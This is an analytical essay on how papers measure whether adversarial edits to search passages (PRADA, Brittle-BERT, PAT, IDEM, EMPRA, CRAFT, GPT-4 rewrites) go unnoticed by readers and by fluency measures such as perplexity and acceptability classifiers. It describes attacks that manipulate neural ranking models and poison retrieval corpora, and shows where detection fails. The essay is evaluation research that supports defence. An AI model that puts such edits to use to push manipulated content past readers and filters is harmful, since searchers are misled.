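Bigdeli and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with seven kinds of edit. They compared EMPRA, their own method, with IDEM, PAT, PRADA, Brittle-BERT, the query-prepending control and edits by GPT-4. They gave GPT-4 the query and the passage and asked it to make the passage rank higher while preserving its content and structure. Two annotators saw each passage with its query, judged whether the passage looked manipulated, and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

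GPT-4's passages had the highest imperceptibility score, 0.64, compared with 0.63 for IDEM and 0.59 for EMPRA. They also had the highest fluency rating, 3.72. In the paper's example, the query is "Can anyone take prenatal vitamins?", and the target passage gives brief advice about vitamins in pregnancy. GPT-4 rewrote every sentence and added the question "Can individuals not expecting to conceive also consider prenatal vitamins?" The result is stilted throughout, with phrases such as "pivotal nutrients", so there is no obvious join between old text and new.

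The unedited passages scored only 0.50, meaning that annotators wrongly suspected them in half of their judgements, as often as if they had tossed a coin. Several methods scored higher than the originals, and Bigdeli and colleagues conclude that these methods can maintain readers' confidence. However, EMPRA's passages still aroused suspicion in about four judgements out of ten, so a method can score higher than the originals without going unnoticed.

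Showing annotators the query may help explain the false alarms. Some of the 32 passages came from the very bottom of the ranking, so they had little to do with the query beside them. An annotator looking for manipulation could easily take this mismatch as a sign of it. Inserting a sentence on the subject of the query would make the same passage seem more relevant, so annotators could rate the edited passage above its original.

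The two annotators also seem to have differed over what counts as manipulation. The clearest case is Brittle-BERT, which picks tokens only for their effect on the ranking. Its version of the vitamin passage starts with fragments like "aanatnat" and "canva". Such passages scored 0.47, with a kappa of 0.01, and the annotators agreed on only 16 of the 32. Probably both saw the gibberish, but one took some of it for damage from copying a web page and did not count that as manipulation.

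Their fluency ratings are not much more informative. The averages for all eight types of passage range from 3.33 to 3.72, and Brittle-BERT's average of 3.36 is close to the originals' 3.59. Kappa for fluency ranged from 0.01 to 0.35. In the 2026 version of the paper, Bigdeli and colleagues add two more sets of test queries and again describe EMPRA's passages as imperceptible to people and automatic detectors.

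### The scores compared

The table gives the imperceptibility scores from all four tests, with kappa in brackets. The weakened versions of PAT are left out.

| Type of passage | PRADA test (2022) | PAT test (2022) | IDEM test (2023) | EMPRA test (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.88 (0.48) | – | 0.69 (0.44) | 0.50 (0.29) |
| Repeated keywords | 0.06 (0.65) | – | – | – |
| Query-prepending control | – | 0.10 (0.56) | 0.36 (0.55) | 0.50 (0.50) |
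| PRADA | 0.85 (0.49) | – | 0.45 (0.56) | 0.42 (0.42) |
| Brittle-BERT | – | – | 0.50 (0.43) | 0.47 (0.01) |
| PAT | – | 0.70 (0.62) | 0.55 (0.69) | 0.55 (0.31) |
| IDEM, up to 100 candidates | – | – | 0.78 (0.11) | – |
| IDEM, up to 500 candidates | – | – | 0.64 (0.54) | 0.63 (0.20) |
| EMPRA | – | – | – | 0.59 (0.48) |
| Edited by GPT-4 | – | – | – | 0.64 (0.26) |

The scores for PRADA, Brittle-BERT, PAT and the stronger setting of IDEM each differed by at most 0.03 between the 2023 and 2024 tests. This is some evidence that the scores reflect the edits and not just chance variation in the annotators' judgements. Oddly, though, annotators raised false alarms in 31% of their judgements of unedited passages in one test and 50% in the other.

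The control's score varied even more, rising from 0.10 to 0.36 and then to 0.50, although its edit is always the same. The choice of passages probably accounts for part of the rise. Liu and colleagues used only passages from the bottom of the ranking, where the added question has little in common with the text after it. Bigdeli and colleagues also used passages from ranks 51 to 100, which are often on a subject close to that of the query. In their vitamin example, the control begins "Can anyone take prenatal vitamins? Always let your health care provider know" and continues with the original text. This looks much like a page of frequently asked questions, where an opening question is normal. How noticeable the edit is may therefore depend on the passage.

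### Why PRADA's scores differ so much

PRADA scored 0.85 in the test by its own developers and about half as much, 0.45 and 0.42, in the tests by Chen and colleagues and Bigdeli and colleagues. The tests differed in at least six ways that could have contributed:

- **Length of the text.** The first test used whole web documents, on average about twenty times as long as the passages in the later tests, so an odd word was easier to miss.
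- **Number of changed words.** PRADA could try up to 50 replacements in a document and up to 20 in a passage, but it kept only those that improved the rank. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, it changed 4.0% of the words in documents, about half its share in passages. Simpler methods that always replaced 50 words changed 13.0% of a document, so PRADA's share corresponds to roughly 15 words. These are more changes in total than in a passage, but they are spread much more thinly.
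- **Target passages.** The EMPRA test, unlike the first one, included passages from the very bottom of the ranking, and both later tests used a different ranking model.
- **Readers.** The first paper does not describe its three labellers. The annotators in the IDEM test understood ranking attacks and may have known what a forced synonym looks like.
- **Instructions.** The labellers in the first test judged whether a document had been attacked, and the annotators in the EMPRA test judged whether a passage appeared to be manipulated, with the query in view.
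- **Other texts in the test.** A third of the texts in the first test were untouched, and another third contained blatant repetition. In the later tests, only one passage in seven or eight was untouched, and many of the edits were subtle. Annotators who keep coming across edited text may start to expect it, much as the judges in the study by Tonni and colleagues grew more suspicious when they knew that most sentences were altered.

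In an example from the EMPRA paper, PRADA replaced 6 of the 43 words in a passage about vitamins. "Health care provider" became "health care purveyor", "minerals" became "metallurgical", and "you are taking" became "you are took". That is about one word in seven, compared with an average of one in 25 in the long documents. Few readers would find this passage normal, even if they knew nothing about search attacks.

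The researchers' interests may also have played a part. Wu and colleagues were testing their own method, PRADA, while the later researchers were testing a competitor's. PAT also did better in its developers' test (0.70) than in the two later ones (0.55 in both). But IDEM's stronger setting scored about the same with its developers (0.64) as with their competitors (0.63), and Bigdeli and colleagues reported a lower score for their own method, EMPRA, than for IDEM or GPT-4. The remaining differences could have arisen without bias, because developers naturally test a method on the kind of text it suits, and PRADA suits long documents. Wu and colleagues name short documents as a weakness, although they mean that the attack may fail to raise the rank.

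Greater suspicion among the later readers can explain only part of the fall in PRADA's score. Between the first test and the IDEM test, the score for unedited text fell by 0.19, but PRADA's fell by 0.40. Between the IDEM test and the EMPRA test, the score for unedited text fell by another 0.19, while PRADA's hardly changed. The length of the text and the density of the changes are the most likely causes of the rest, because they determine how much a reader has to overlook. To confirm this, researchers would have to show the same annotators PRADA's edits in both long documents and short passages, which none of these four tests did. Until then, the scores of 0.45 and 0.42 are a better guide to passages than the score of 0.85, which came from long web pages.

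## How far these tests support a claim of imperceptibility

The claim that people do not notice an edit usually rests on an inference in three steps:

1. Readers called the edited passages normal about as often as the unedited ones.
2. Therefore people cannot tell the two apart.
3. Therefore ordinary searchers will not notice the edit.

None of the papers sets out the inference in this form. Bigdeli and colleagues come closest, when they treat scores above those of the originals as a sign that an edit preserves readers' confidence. Step 1 only describes a result, and it is accurate for some edits. Liu and colleagues cannot support even step 1 for PAT, because they showed their annotators no unedited passages. Steps 2 and 3 go beyond the data and can fail for different reasons.

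### Separating detection from suspicion

An imperceptibility score depends on both how well readers can tell edited passages from unedited ones and how readily they call any text manipulated. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the two. Recent studies of whether people recognise machine-made content also use it, including *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) and *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test.

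The hit rate is the share of judgements on edited passages that say "manipulated". The false-alarm rate is the same share for unedited passages. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

This d' is unrelated to the edited passage d′ in the attacker's formula. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If readers suspect edited and unedited passages equally often, d' is 0. With a d' of 1, a reader with no bias towards either answer would be right 69% of the time.

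PRADA appeared in three tests that included unedited text. Its developers, Wu and colleagues, reported scores of 0.85 for edited documents and 0.88 for originals, which gives a hit rate of 0.15 and a false-alarm rate of 0.12. The same subtraction works for the other two tests:

- PRADA test: z(0.15) − z(0.12) = −1.036 + 1.175 = 0.14
- IDEM test: z(0.55) − z(0.31) = 0.126 + 0.496 = 0.62
- EMPRA test: z(0.58) − z(0.50) = 0.202 − 0 = 0.20

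None of the papers reports d'. These figures come from applying the formula to the published scores, with the judgements of all annotators pooled.

Ranking the tests by d' instead of raw score changes their order. By raw score, PRADA's edits were best hidden in the first test (0.85) and most exposed in the EMPRA test (0.42), with the IDEM test just above it (0.45). By d', readers did best in the IDEM test, and about as well in the EMPRA test as in the first. Readers with no leaning toward either answer would have been right 53% of the time in the first test, 62% in the IDEM test and 54% in the EMPRA test.

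The order changes because the readers differed in how readily they called any text manipulated. This tendency is usually measured by the criterion, c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is positive when readers lean towards calling text "normal". It is about 1.1 in the first test, 0.2 in the second and −0.1 in the third. The labellers in the first test seldom called anything manipulated unless it contained long runs of repeated words, so PRADA could be expected to score high.

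Tonni and colleagues' ratings on a five-point suspicion scale show how well the method can separate raters' ability to detect edits from the threshold for suspicion. Counting every score above 1 as suspicion, instead of only 4 and 5, more than triples the false-alarm rate but lowers d' only from 0.34 to 0.27.

The same calculation for the other edits gives this table.

| Type of passage | d' in the PRADA test | d' in the IDEM test | d' in the EMPRA test |
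|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated keywords | 2.73 | – | – |
| Query-prepending control | – | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| PRADA | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Brittle-BERT | – | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| PAT | – | 0.37 | −0.13 |
| IDEM, up to 100 candidates | – | −0.28 | – |
| IDEM, up to 500 candidates | – | 0.14 | −0.33 |
| EMPRA | – | – | −0.23 |
| Edited by GPT-4 | – | – | −0.36 |

Four methods appeared in both of the later tests with nearly the same raw scores, but their d' values are 0.42 to 0.50 lower in the EMPRA test. The whole drop comes from the unedited passages, which were judged more suspicious in that test. Every figure in a column depends on the same 64 judgements of unedited text, so an unlucky sample of originals would shift the whole column. d' also cannot correct for a poor comparison, such as one in which originals look suspicious only because they do not fit the query beside them.

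A negative d' means that readers suspected the originals more than the edited passages. If such a value were real, it would not show that people cannot tell the two apart. They would be telling them apart and naming the wrong one, and a reader who learned to reverse the rule would do better than chance. Something similar happens with machine-written text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants found the human text the more readable of a pair only about 30% of the time, but tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Feedback on their answers weakened the habit. Readers with that habit would favour GPT-4's smooth rewrites over untidy web text. (The values in the table are too uncertain to establish this for search passages.)

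Pooling can also hide how well individual annotators detect edits. Suppose two annotators each have a d' of 1, but one is very trusting, with a hit rate of 16% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and the other is very suspicious, with rates of 98% and 84%. Their pooled rates are 57% and 43%, which give a d' of only 0.34. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people recognise AI teammates, therefore calculates d' for each participant as well. It adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, because a rate of exactly 0 or 1 would make z infinite. The search papers do not publish scores for individual annotators, so nobody can repeat this for them. The two annotators in the EMPRA test seem to have had different ideas of manipulation, so a pooled d' for them is likely to be too low.

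### Uncertainty and equivalence

In the IDEM test, annotators called 78% of the passages from the method's gentler setting normal, compared with 69% of the unedited ones. Each figure rests on 64 judgements, so the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of the error due to sampling, is

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 64 + 0.69 × 0.31 / 64) ≈ 0.08

The gap of 0.09 is barely larger than that. A 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.24, so people in general might call IDEM's passages normal slightly less often than originals, or a good deal more often. This interval is too narrow, because the formula treats the judgements as independent, although two people judged each passage and only four people supplied all the judgements.

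The d' values are no more precise. On the same generous assumption, the interval for PRADA is 0.18 to 1.07 in the IDEM test and −0.24 to 0.64 in the EMPRA test. These intervals overlap, so readers may have been equally good at spotting PRADA's edits in both tests. The new order of the tests is a reason to distrust the raw scores, but it isn't reliable itself.

Small tests can still establish large differences. IDEM's gentler setting scored 0.78 and PRADA scored 0.45 in the same test, a gap of about four standard errors. This is good evidence that those annotators found IDEM's edits less suspicious than PRADA's. Chen and colleagues were mainly interested in comparing IDEM with rival methods, which does not require showing that the edits go unnoticed.

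To support a claim of imperceptibility, researchers often point out that they found no statistically significant difference between edited and unedited passages. But a small test will usually find no significant difference even when a real difference exists. Suppose people call an edited passage normal ten percentage points less often than an original. With 64 judgements of each and a false-alarm rate like that in the IDEM test, researchers would find a significant difference only about one time in five.

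Statisticians call this probability "power" and usually want it to be at least 80%. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, give an example in which 65% of people prefer one of two dialogue systems. A test with 100 people has more than an 80% chance of finding the preference, and a test with 25 people has about a 30% chance. They conclude that the most common designs for human ratings of text are too small to find small differences. They also warn that when an underpowered test finds a significant difference, it tends to exaggerate its size. This may apply to some of the larger gaps between attack methods.

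*Can Humans Detect AI?* collected enough judgements to detect a small difference. Its judges preferred the warned writers' texts in 54.13% of 1,999 judgements. If all the judgements were independent, the 95% interval was roughly 52% to 56%, which excludes the 50% expected from guessing. For a choice between two texts, d' is √2 times the z-score of the share chosen, or about 0.15 here. PRADA's d' in its developers' test was 0.14. With 64 pairs instead of 1,999, a preference of that size would most likely have been indistinguishable from guessing.

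An equivalence test assumes that there is a difference large enough to matter unless the data rule it out. Before collecting data, researchers fix a margin, the largest difference they would still regard as unimportant. To rule out a difference that large in either direction, the 90% confidence interval has to lie entirely inside the margin. A sample that is too small will produce a wide interval and fail, whereas it would easily produce "no significant difference" in an ordinary significance test.

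With a margin of ten percentage points, the published results give mixed answers:

- For IDEM's gentler setting, the interval is −0.04 to 0.22, so equivalence fails. An attacker would not mind if edited passages looked more normal than originals, however, and if only the lower limit matters, this setting passes.
- For IDEM's stronger setting, the interval is −0.19 to 0.09, so it fails on the side that matters to an attacker.
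- For PRADA in long documents, the interval is about −0.06 to 0, even after a correction for the agreement between labellers. It passes.

PRADA's result in long web documents is therefore the best evidence for step 2 in any of the papers, but only three people made the 1,080 judgements of each version. Having the same three people judge more documents would not have shown how others would judge them. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) examined this problem with simulated ratings. It kept the number of documents at 100, with three judgements per summary, and found that statistical power dropped sharply when only a few annotators made all the judgements.

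### What low agreement means

Chen and colleagues attribute the low agreement between annotators in IDEM's gentler setting (a kappa of 0.11) to good concealment. According to the survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), low agreement can mean that the texts do not reliably differ, which fits this explanation, or that the task was poorly defined. If the task was poorly defined, the annotators may have guessed or each followed a private rule, and their average is weak evidence of what other readers would notice.

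The counts behind the score are close to what guessing would produce. Two annotators answering at random, with the same overall share of "normal" answers, would have agreed on about 21 of the 32 passages and would both have suspected the same one or two. The actual annotators agreed on 22 and both suspected the same two.

That does not settle which reading is right, since people who see nothing wrong and must still answer will also guess. A more basic objection to treating a low kappa as a sign of concealment is that readers would respond to a truly invisible edit, such as a Latin letter swapped for its Cyrillic double, exactly as they respond to the original passage, including any oddity already there. Perfect concealment in the IDEM test should therefore produce the same kappa as the unedited passages, about 0.44, and 0.11 is too low to fit that.

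The lower kappa may be due to chance. With 32 passages, its standard error is about 0.23, so its confidence interval runs from about −0.35 to 0.57, which easily includes the kappa for the originals.

Low agreement is not a reliable sign of good concealment. In the EMPRA test, kappa for Brittle-BERT was 0.01, the lowest value in any of the tests, although its passages started with gibberish.

Researchers also interpret the same kappa value in opposite ways. Chen and colleagues count the kappa of 0.54 for IDEM's stronger setting as moderate agreement. In *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written Hindi, annotators judging the origin of texts also had a kappa of 0.54, and the paper presents this as evidence that human and machine text are difficult to distinguish. Kappa alone supports neither conclusion, because it doesn't measure whether the answers were correct.

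Kappa can also be low when most answers fall into one category. For example, *Frankentext* (2025), a study of stories assembled from fragments of human writing, reports low kappas alongside raw agreement of 67% to 97%. Papers should therefore report raw agreement as well as kappa.

The fluency ratings in the EMPRA test have a different problem, which is that the annotators agreed barely more than chance would predict. Kappa was 0.01 for EMPRA's passages, 0.01 for IDEM's and 0.02 for the originals. Concealment cannot explain these values, since the annotators were rating how well the text read and the originals contained nothing to conceal. The annotators evidently used the five-point scale differently. Ordinary kappa may exaggerate their disagreement, because it treats ratings of 3 and 4 as no closer than ratings of 1 and 5. Liu and colleagues instead measured agreement on fluency with Kendall's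 tau, which takes account of order, and got values from 0.66 to 0.90. With agreement as low as in the EMPRA test, the average ratings of 3.42 for EMPRA's passages and 3.59 for the originals don't establish whether the edit harmed fluency.

### From annotators to searchers

Even if some annotators cannot tell edited passages from originals, step 3 still requires showing that the result holds for people who are searching for something. Searchers differ from annotators in some ways that make them more likely to notice edits and in others that make them less likely.

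The researchers asked annotators whether passages had been manipulated, so all the annotators knew that some might be. Searchers normally have no such warning. In the study of chatbot conversations mentioned earlier, warned people were right far more often, but in the study by Tonni and colleagues, they also suspected more innocent text. An edit that gets past warned readers will probably get past unwarned ones. However, an edit that warned readers catch may still deceive searchers, so a poor score in these tests does not prove that an attack would fail in use.

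The share of edited texts also matters. Six of every seven passages in the IDEM test had been edited, so "manipulated" was a sensible guess when readers were unsure. Suppose that only one web passage in a hundred has been edited, and that readers respond as they did to PRADA in that test. Among 10,000 passages, they would suspect 55 of the 100 edited ones and 3,069 of the 9,900 unedited ones, so fewer than 2% of the passages they suspected would have been edited.

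A rational reader would respond by demanding much stronger evidence before calling a passage manipulated. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study in which language models judged whether texts were machine-written, calculates that if the stated share of machine texts rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge should raise the odds for each text 16-fold. The odds that a passage has been edited are nearly 600 times lower on a web with one edited passage in a hundred than in the IDEM test. On such a web, a reader with a d' of 0.62 who wanted to be right as often as possible would almost never call a passage manipulated. Even at the d' of 2.73 measured for repeated keywords in the PRADA test, such a reader would flag fewer than four in ten of the documents containing them. Step 3 may therefore be true of both crude and subtle edits, because searchers have little reason to look for either.

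Differences in expertise also complicate the comparison. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) recruited 19 native speakers who worked on language models to estimate the best that people can do at recognising machine text. The graduate students in the IDEM test may not provide a similar estimate, because they understood ranking attacks but were not necessarily familiar with the subjects of the passages. In the EMPRA paper's example about prenatal vitamins, IDEM inserted "Children, not pregnant mothers, cannot take prenatal vitamins." A computer scientist might accept this as clumsy writing, while a pregnant woman who had just spoken to her doctor would know that something was wrong. She might not suspect manipulation, but she would probably stop trusting the passage.

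The annotators also judged passages one at a time, and no test placed an edited passage on a page of results. An insertion that contradicts the other results could stand out on such a page. But the page could also help hide the edit, because search engines often display only an extract that matches the query, and an inserted sentence is likely to match well. If the engine shows that sentence without the text around it, readers won't see the awkward transition that might have revealed the edit.

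### A better test

Human evaluations outside research on attacks have similar weaknesses. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from language-technology conferences in which people judged longer generated texts. Only about half of the papers included the guidelines given to annotators, and power calculations were exceedingly rare. (Bigdeli and colleagues do publish their guidelines.) Larger samples alone may not be enough. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found that, for small differences between summarising systems, statistical power was about 0.20 with 100 texts and about 0.50 with 500.

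*Judge the Judges* (2019), a study of machine-written product reviews, is a better model. It calculated in advance that it needed at least 111 reviews from each generator and used 150. It recruited 900 readers, gave each ten genuine and ten machine-written reviews, and collected five judgements on every review.

For an equivalence test on search passages, the number of independent judgements needed for each version is roughly

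n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

Here p is the share that readers call normal and δ is the margin. The two constants set a 5% risk of wrongly declaring equivalence and an 80% chance of confirming it when there is no real difference. If p is 0.7 and the margin is ten points, n is about 360, nearly six times the 64 in the later tests. Halving the margin to five points raises n to about 1,440.

A suitable study could use 400 target passages, each in four versions. The first is unedited, the second contains the edit being tested, and the third begins with the search query, to check that readers are paying attention. The fourth contains an ordinary edit, such as a correction or an update, that changes about as much text but isn't meant to raise the passage's rank. Without this version, researchers cannot tell whether readers are noticing manipulation or any revision at all.

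The study would need about 400 readers from the general public. In the first part, nobody mentions manipulation. Each reader carries out twelve searches, each with a page of ten results, and sees three target passages in each version but never the same passage twice. Only 9 of the 120 results are edited. The reader answers the query, marks any result they would not rely on, and gives a reason. People who do not know which version the reader saw then separate suspicions of tampering from complaints that a result is off topic.

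This yields 1,200 judgements of each version, three per text. If readers agree about as much as they did on the originals in the IDEM test, these carry as much information as about 640 independent judgements. However, the margin has to suit the rate at which readers mark passages. Unwarned readers may mark only 3% of unedited passages, in which case a ten-point margin would be far too wide. A three-point margin would require about 550 independent judgements, which the design can still provide.

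In the second part, the same readers are told that half of a new set of 20 passages have been edited to rank higher. They rate each passage on a scale from "certainly normal" to "certainly manipulated". The scale lets researchers calculate d' across every threshold, not just the one each reader happened to choose. Testing a separate group of people who know the subjects, or who work on search spam, would indicate how well the most capable readers can detect the edits.

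The analysis should treat both readers and passages as samples from larger populations, because the claim is about people and web pages in general. Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation, which means generating artificial judgements under stated assumptions, running the planned analysis on them, and counting how often it succeeds. The published report should include the items listed in two reporting guides, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) and *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), including the exact questions, the number and background of the readers, the power calculation and the agreement between readers.

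The two parts could well lead to different conclusions. Suppose warned readers reach a d' of 0.6, but unwarned readers mark edited results no more often than unedited ones. Then people can tell the passages apart when warned, but searchers do not notice the edit, and the attack would work only as long as nobody warned them.

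## Fluency and its automatic measures

Papers on search attacks mostly use programs, not readers, to show that an edited passage still reads well. These programs estimate fluency, which is how well a text reads as grammatical, connected language. A text can be grammatical without being connected. In the orchard shop's advertisement, for example, every sentence is grammatical, but the added sentence about pruning does not connect with the sentences around it. Most automatic measures react strongly to bad wording within a sentence but only weakly, if at all, to a poor connection between sentences.

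Three common measures of fluency are perplexity, the number of errors a grammar checker reports, and the output of a classifier trained to recognise acceptable English.

### Perplexity

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, based on the words before it. Perplexity (PPL) expresses how improbable the model found the words that actually came. Bigdeli and colleagues (2024) define it as

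PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

where N is the number of words and P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) is the probability of each word given all the earlier ones. In practice the models count tokens, which may be pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same.

The last sentence of the orchard advertisement is "We are open all year". If a model gives these five words probabilities of 0.05, 0.2, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.5, their product is 0.00001. The perplexity is the fifth root of 1/0.00001, which is 10. Loosely speaking, the model's uncertainty is the same as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words at each step. If "season" replaces "year" and the model gives it a probability of 0.005, the product falls to 0.0000001 and the perplexity rises to about 25. One slightly odd word more than doubles the perplexity because the sentence is so short.

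Chen and colleagues used GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, to calculate the perplexity of 5,000 target passages from ranks 51 to 100 and another 5,000 from the bottom of the ranking. They also ran 100 passages of each type through Grammarly, a commercial writing checker that counts spelling, grammar and punctuation errors and gives an overall quality score.

| Type of passage | Perplexity, ranks 51–100 | Perplexity, ranks 996–1,000 | Errors per passage | Quality score |
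|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.3 | 50.5 | 1.80 | 59 |
| Query-prepending control | 45.4 | 67.5 | 2.39 | 49 |
| PRADA | 94.4 | 154.4 | 5.51 | 22 |
| Brittle-BERT | 107.9 | 152.5 | 3.74 | 41 |
| PAT | 50.9 | 71.4 | 2.40 | 52 |
| IDEM, up to 100 candidates | 36.2 | 54.6 | 2.29 | 57 |
| IDEM, up to 500 candidates | 36.4 | 54.9 | 2.31 | 57 |

PRADA and Brittle-BERT multiply perplexity by 2.5 to 3, as one would expect from methods that force in near-synonyms or choose tokens purely for their effect on the ranking. IDEM's sentences leave perplexity almost unchanged, and lower it slightly on passages from ranks 51 to 100.

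These are averages, so a high value may come from a few badly damaged passages. If nine passages have a perplexity of 30 and the tenth has one of 1,000, the mean is 127, although no passage has a perplexity near that. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting whole distributions on a logarithmic scale, which few later papers have done.

### Grammar checkers and acceptability classifiers

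People can inspect the errors a grammar checker flags one by one. A checker also catches some problems that perplexity misses, which is why Liu and colleagues used two online checkers. But error counts need a baseline. Chen and colleagues' unedited passages already averaged 1.80 errors, so IDEM's average of 2.31 amounts to about one extra error for every two passages. The query-prepending control did nearly as well as IDEM, with 2.39 errors. Grammarly's quality score separates the two more clearly, at 49 for the control and 57 for IDEM.

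The second kind of program in this group is an acceptability classifier. Bigdeli and colleagues used a version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a collection of example sentences from the linguistics literature, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and texts with low scores count as flagged. CoLA's examples are single, mostly tidy sentences, unlike web passages, which have several sentences, headings and stray punctuation.

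Bigdeli and colleagues report all three measures in their 2026 paper on CRAFT. They used another checker, LanguageTool, to count errors in 100 passages of each type, and calculated perplexity and acceptability for all the target passages of 200 test queries. CRAFT appears twice because they trained it on two openly available language models, one from the Qwen family and one from Llama.

| Type of passage | Errors per passage | Perplexity | Acceptability (0–1) |
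|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.2 | 45.1 | 0.8 |
| PRADA | 8.5 | 118.4 | 0.5 |
| Brittle-BERT | 5.6 | 135.3 | 0.2 |
| PAT | 3.4 | 54.7 | 0.5 |
| IDEM | 2.4 | 43.7 | 0.7 |
| EMPRA | 4.0 | 40.0 | 0.6 |
| AttChain | 2.1 | 46.5 | 0.6 |
| CRAFT (Qwen) | 2.2 | 44.8 | 0.7 |
| CRAFT (Llama) | 2.2 | 42.5 | 0.8 |

The measures give consistent results for the crude edits but conflicting results for the good ones. EMPRA has the lowest perplexity in the table but nearly twice as many errors as the unedited passages. AttChain has the fewest errors but an acceptability score well below that of the originals. CRAFT's Llama version is the only method that matches or beats the originals on every measure, which is fair support for the claim that its insertions do no grammatical damage. Bigdeli and colleagues also write that IDEM and EMPRA lose some fluency compared with CRAFT. The perplexities in their table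 suggest the opposite, since EMPRA's is lower than that of either CRAFT version and IDEM's is lower than the Qwen version's.

An example from the same paper suggests why EMPRA's perplexity and error count diverge. The query is "learn how to fill out income tax return", and the target passage gives tax advice to employees of religious congregations. EMPRA's addition begins with a lowercase letter, repeats phrases about tax forms from the passage, and breaks off at "Learn how to do U.S." A grammar checker can flag the lowercase letter and the broken ending, but the repeated phrases are easy for a language model to predict.

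Papers differ in what else they measure under this heading. *EMPRA* also reports the Dale–Chall readability score, which uses sentence length and the share of words outside a list of 3,000 familiar ones to estimate the school grade a reader needs. The score is almost useless for finding edits. Passages from ranks 51 to 100 scored 9.8 before PRADA edited them and 9.9 afterward. This can happen because an error like "you are took" consists entirely of familiar words. *Attack-in-the-Chain* includes the average number of queries the attack sends to the ranking model among its measures of naturalness, although readers of the passage can't see this number.

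### Where the scores mislead

Perplexity is an average over the whole text, so a short insertion has less effect in a longer passage. If the added words do not change the probabilities of the others, the logarithm of the new perplexity is the average of the logarithms for the original text and the insertion, weighted by length. For example, adding six words with a perplexity of 370 to a 58-word passage with a perplexity of 37 raises the passage's perplexity to about 46. Adding them to a 1,129-word web document that also starts at 37 raises it to only 37.5.

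Even in a short passage, added text can have little effect on perplexity. In the EMPRA paper's example about prenatal vitamins, the control put "Can anyone take prenatal vitamins?" in front of the text. Perplexity rose only from 19.2 to 20.4, while the passage moved from rank 91 to first place. The question is ordinary English, and it probably made the words "prenatal vitamins" easier to predict when they appeared again two sentences later. An abrupt change of subject makes the first words after it improbable, but the model adjusts within a few words, and the average hides the brief rise in perplexity.

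One remedy is to score only the added words, as Liu and colleagues did. The perplexity of PAT's additions overlapped considerably with that of real passages, while additions from the version with neither language requirement were clearly distinct. But this method requires knowing which words were added, and it doesn't measure how well they join the original text. Readers in the same study rated the prepended queries as highly fluent but still nearly always spotted them.

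Liu and colleagues point out that language models tend to assign low perplexity to repeated tokens, so some clumsy additions could pass for fluent ones. For example, if a model gives each word in a three-word phrase a probability of 0.001, the phrase has a perplexity of 1,000. If the phrase is then written five times in a row, the model may pick up the pattern and give each word after the first three a probability of 0.5. The perplexity of all fifteen words would then be about 7, much lower than that of ordinary prose, although a person would find the repeated version far more suspicious than the single phrase.

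A further difficulty is that much unedited web text is already clumsy. One unedited passage, used as an example in the PAT paper, is about the French and Indian War. It contains "led to the the passing of the Stamp Act" and then repeats almost the whole sentence with the first letter missing. In Chen and colleagues' figures, unedited passages from the bottom of the ranking have an average perplexity of 50.5, and passages from ranks 51 to 100 average 50.9 after editing by PAT. A cut-off that suits one group would therefore be wrong for the other, which matters for automatic filters and for papers that treat a perplexity near 50 as a sign of tampering.

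Because the originals are imperfect, an edited passage can score better than the text it came from. In the vitamin example, EMPRA lowered perplexity from 19.2 to 17.6 and IDEM lowered it to 18.4. Both methods add text written by a language model, and language models assign high probability to such text, so perplexity favours these edits regardless of how readers judge them. The acceptability classifier has the same problem. In the example about tax returns, the original passage scored 0.87, and the score rose to 0.89 after IDEM added "Income tax returns are required for receipt of your income tax return". The added sentence is grammatical but makes no sense, and a classifier that checks only form will accept many sentences like it.

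*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes an extreme case, an attack that adds whole new documents to a collection rather than editing existing ones. The documents are meant to rank highly while containing nothing useful, and the paper calls them nonsensical. On a collection of Quora questions, their average perplexity was 462, compared with 59,469 for documents from an older method that swaps tokens one at a time. These numbers are not comparable with those in the tables above because the paper used a newer language model than GPT-2. More importantly, the perplexity of the new documents overlapped so much with that of real ones that a threshold could hardly separate the two. Their low perplexity showed that the word sequences resembled English, although the documents made no sense.

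The three measures can also conflict on the same edits. To train CRAFT, Bigdeli and colleagues first produced thousands of passages with an inserted sentence. In the 5,000 that started at the bottom of the ranking, average perplexity rose by almost a third, from 51.4 to 67.4, while acceptability stayed at 0.72. The inserted sentences may have been grammatical but off topic, since context affects a sentence's perplexity more than it affects its grammaticality. The paper takes the stable acceptability score as a sign that the text is still natural and calls the rise in perplexity modest or moderate. A critic of the method could as easily have stressed the rise in perplexity and ignored the acceptability score.

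### The scores beside readers' judgements

The EMPRA paper allows the best comparison of programs with people, because it reports results for both on the same eight types of passage. The quality score is again from Grammarly. The "flagged" column gives the share of passages that the acceptability classifier rejected.

| Type of passage | Perplexity | Quality score | Flagged (%) | Imperceptibility score | Fluency, rated by readers (1–5) |
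|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 35.1 | 83.2 | 22 | 0.50 | 3.59 |
| EMPRA | 35.3 | 79.3 | 28 | 0.59 | 3.42 |
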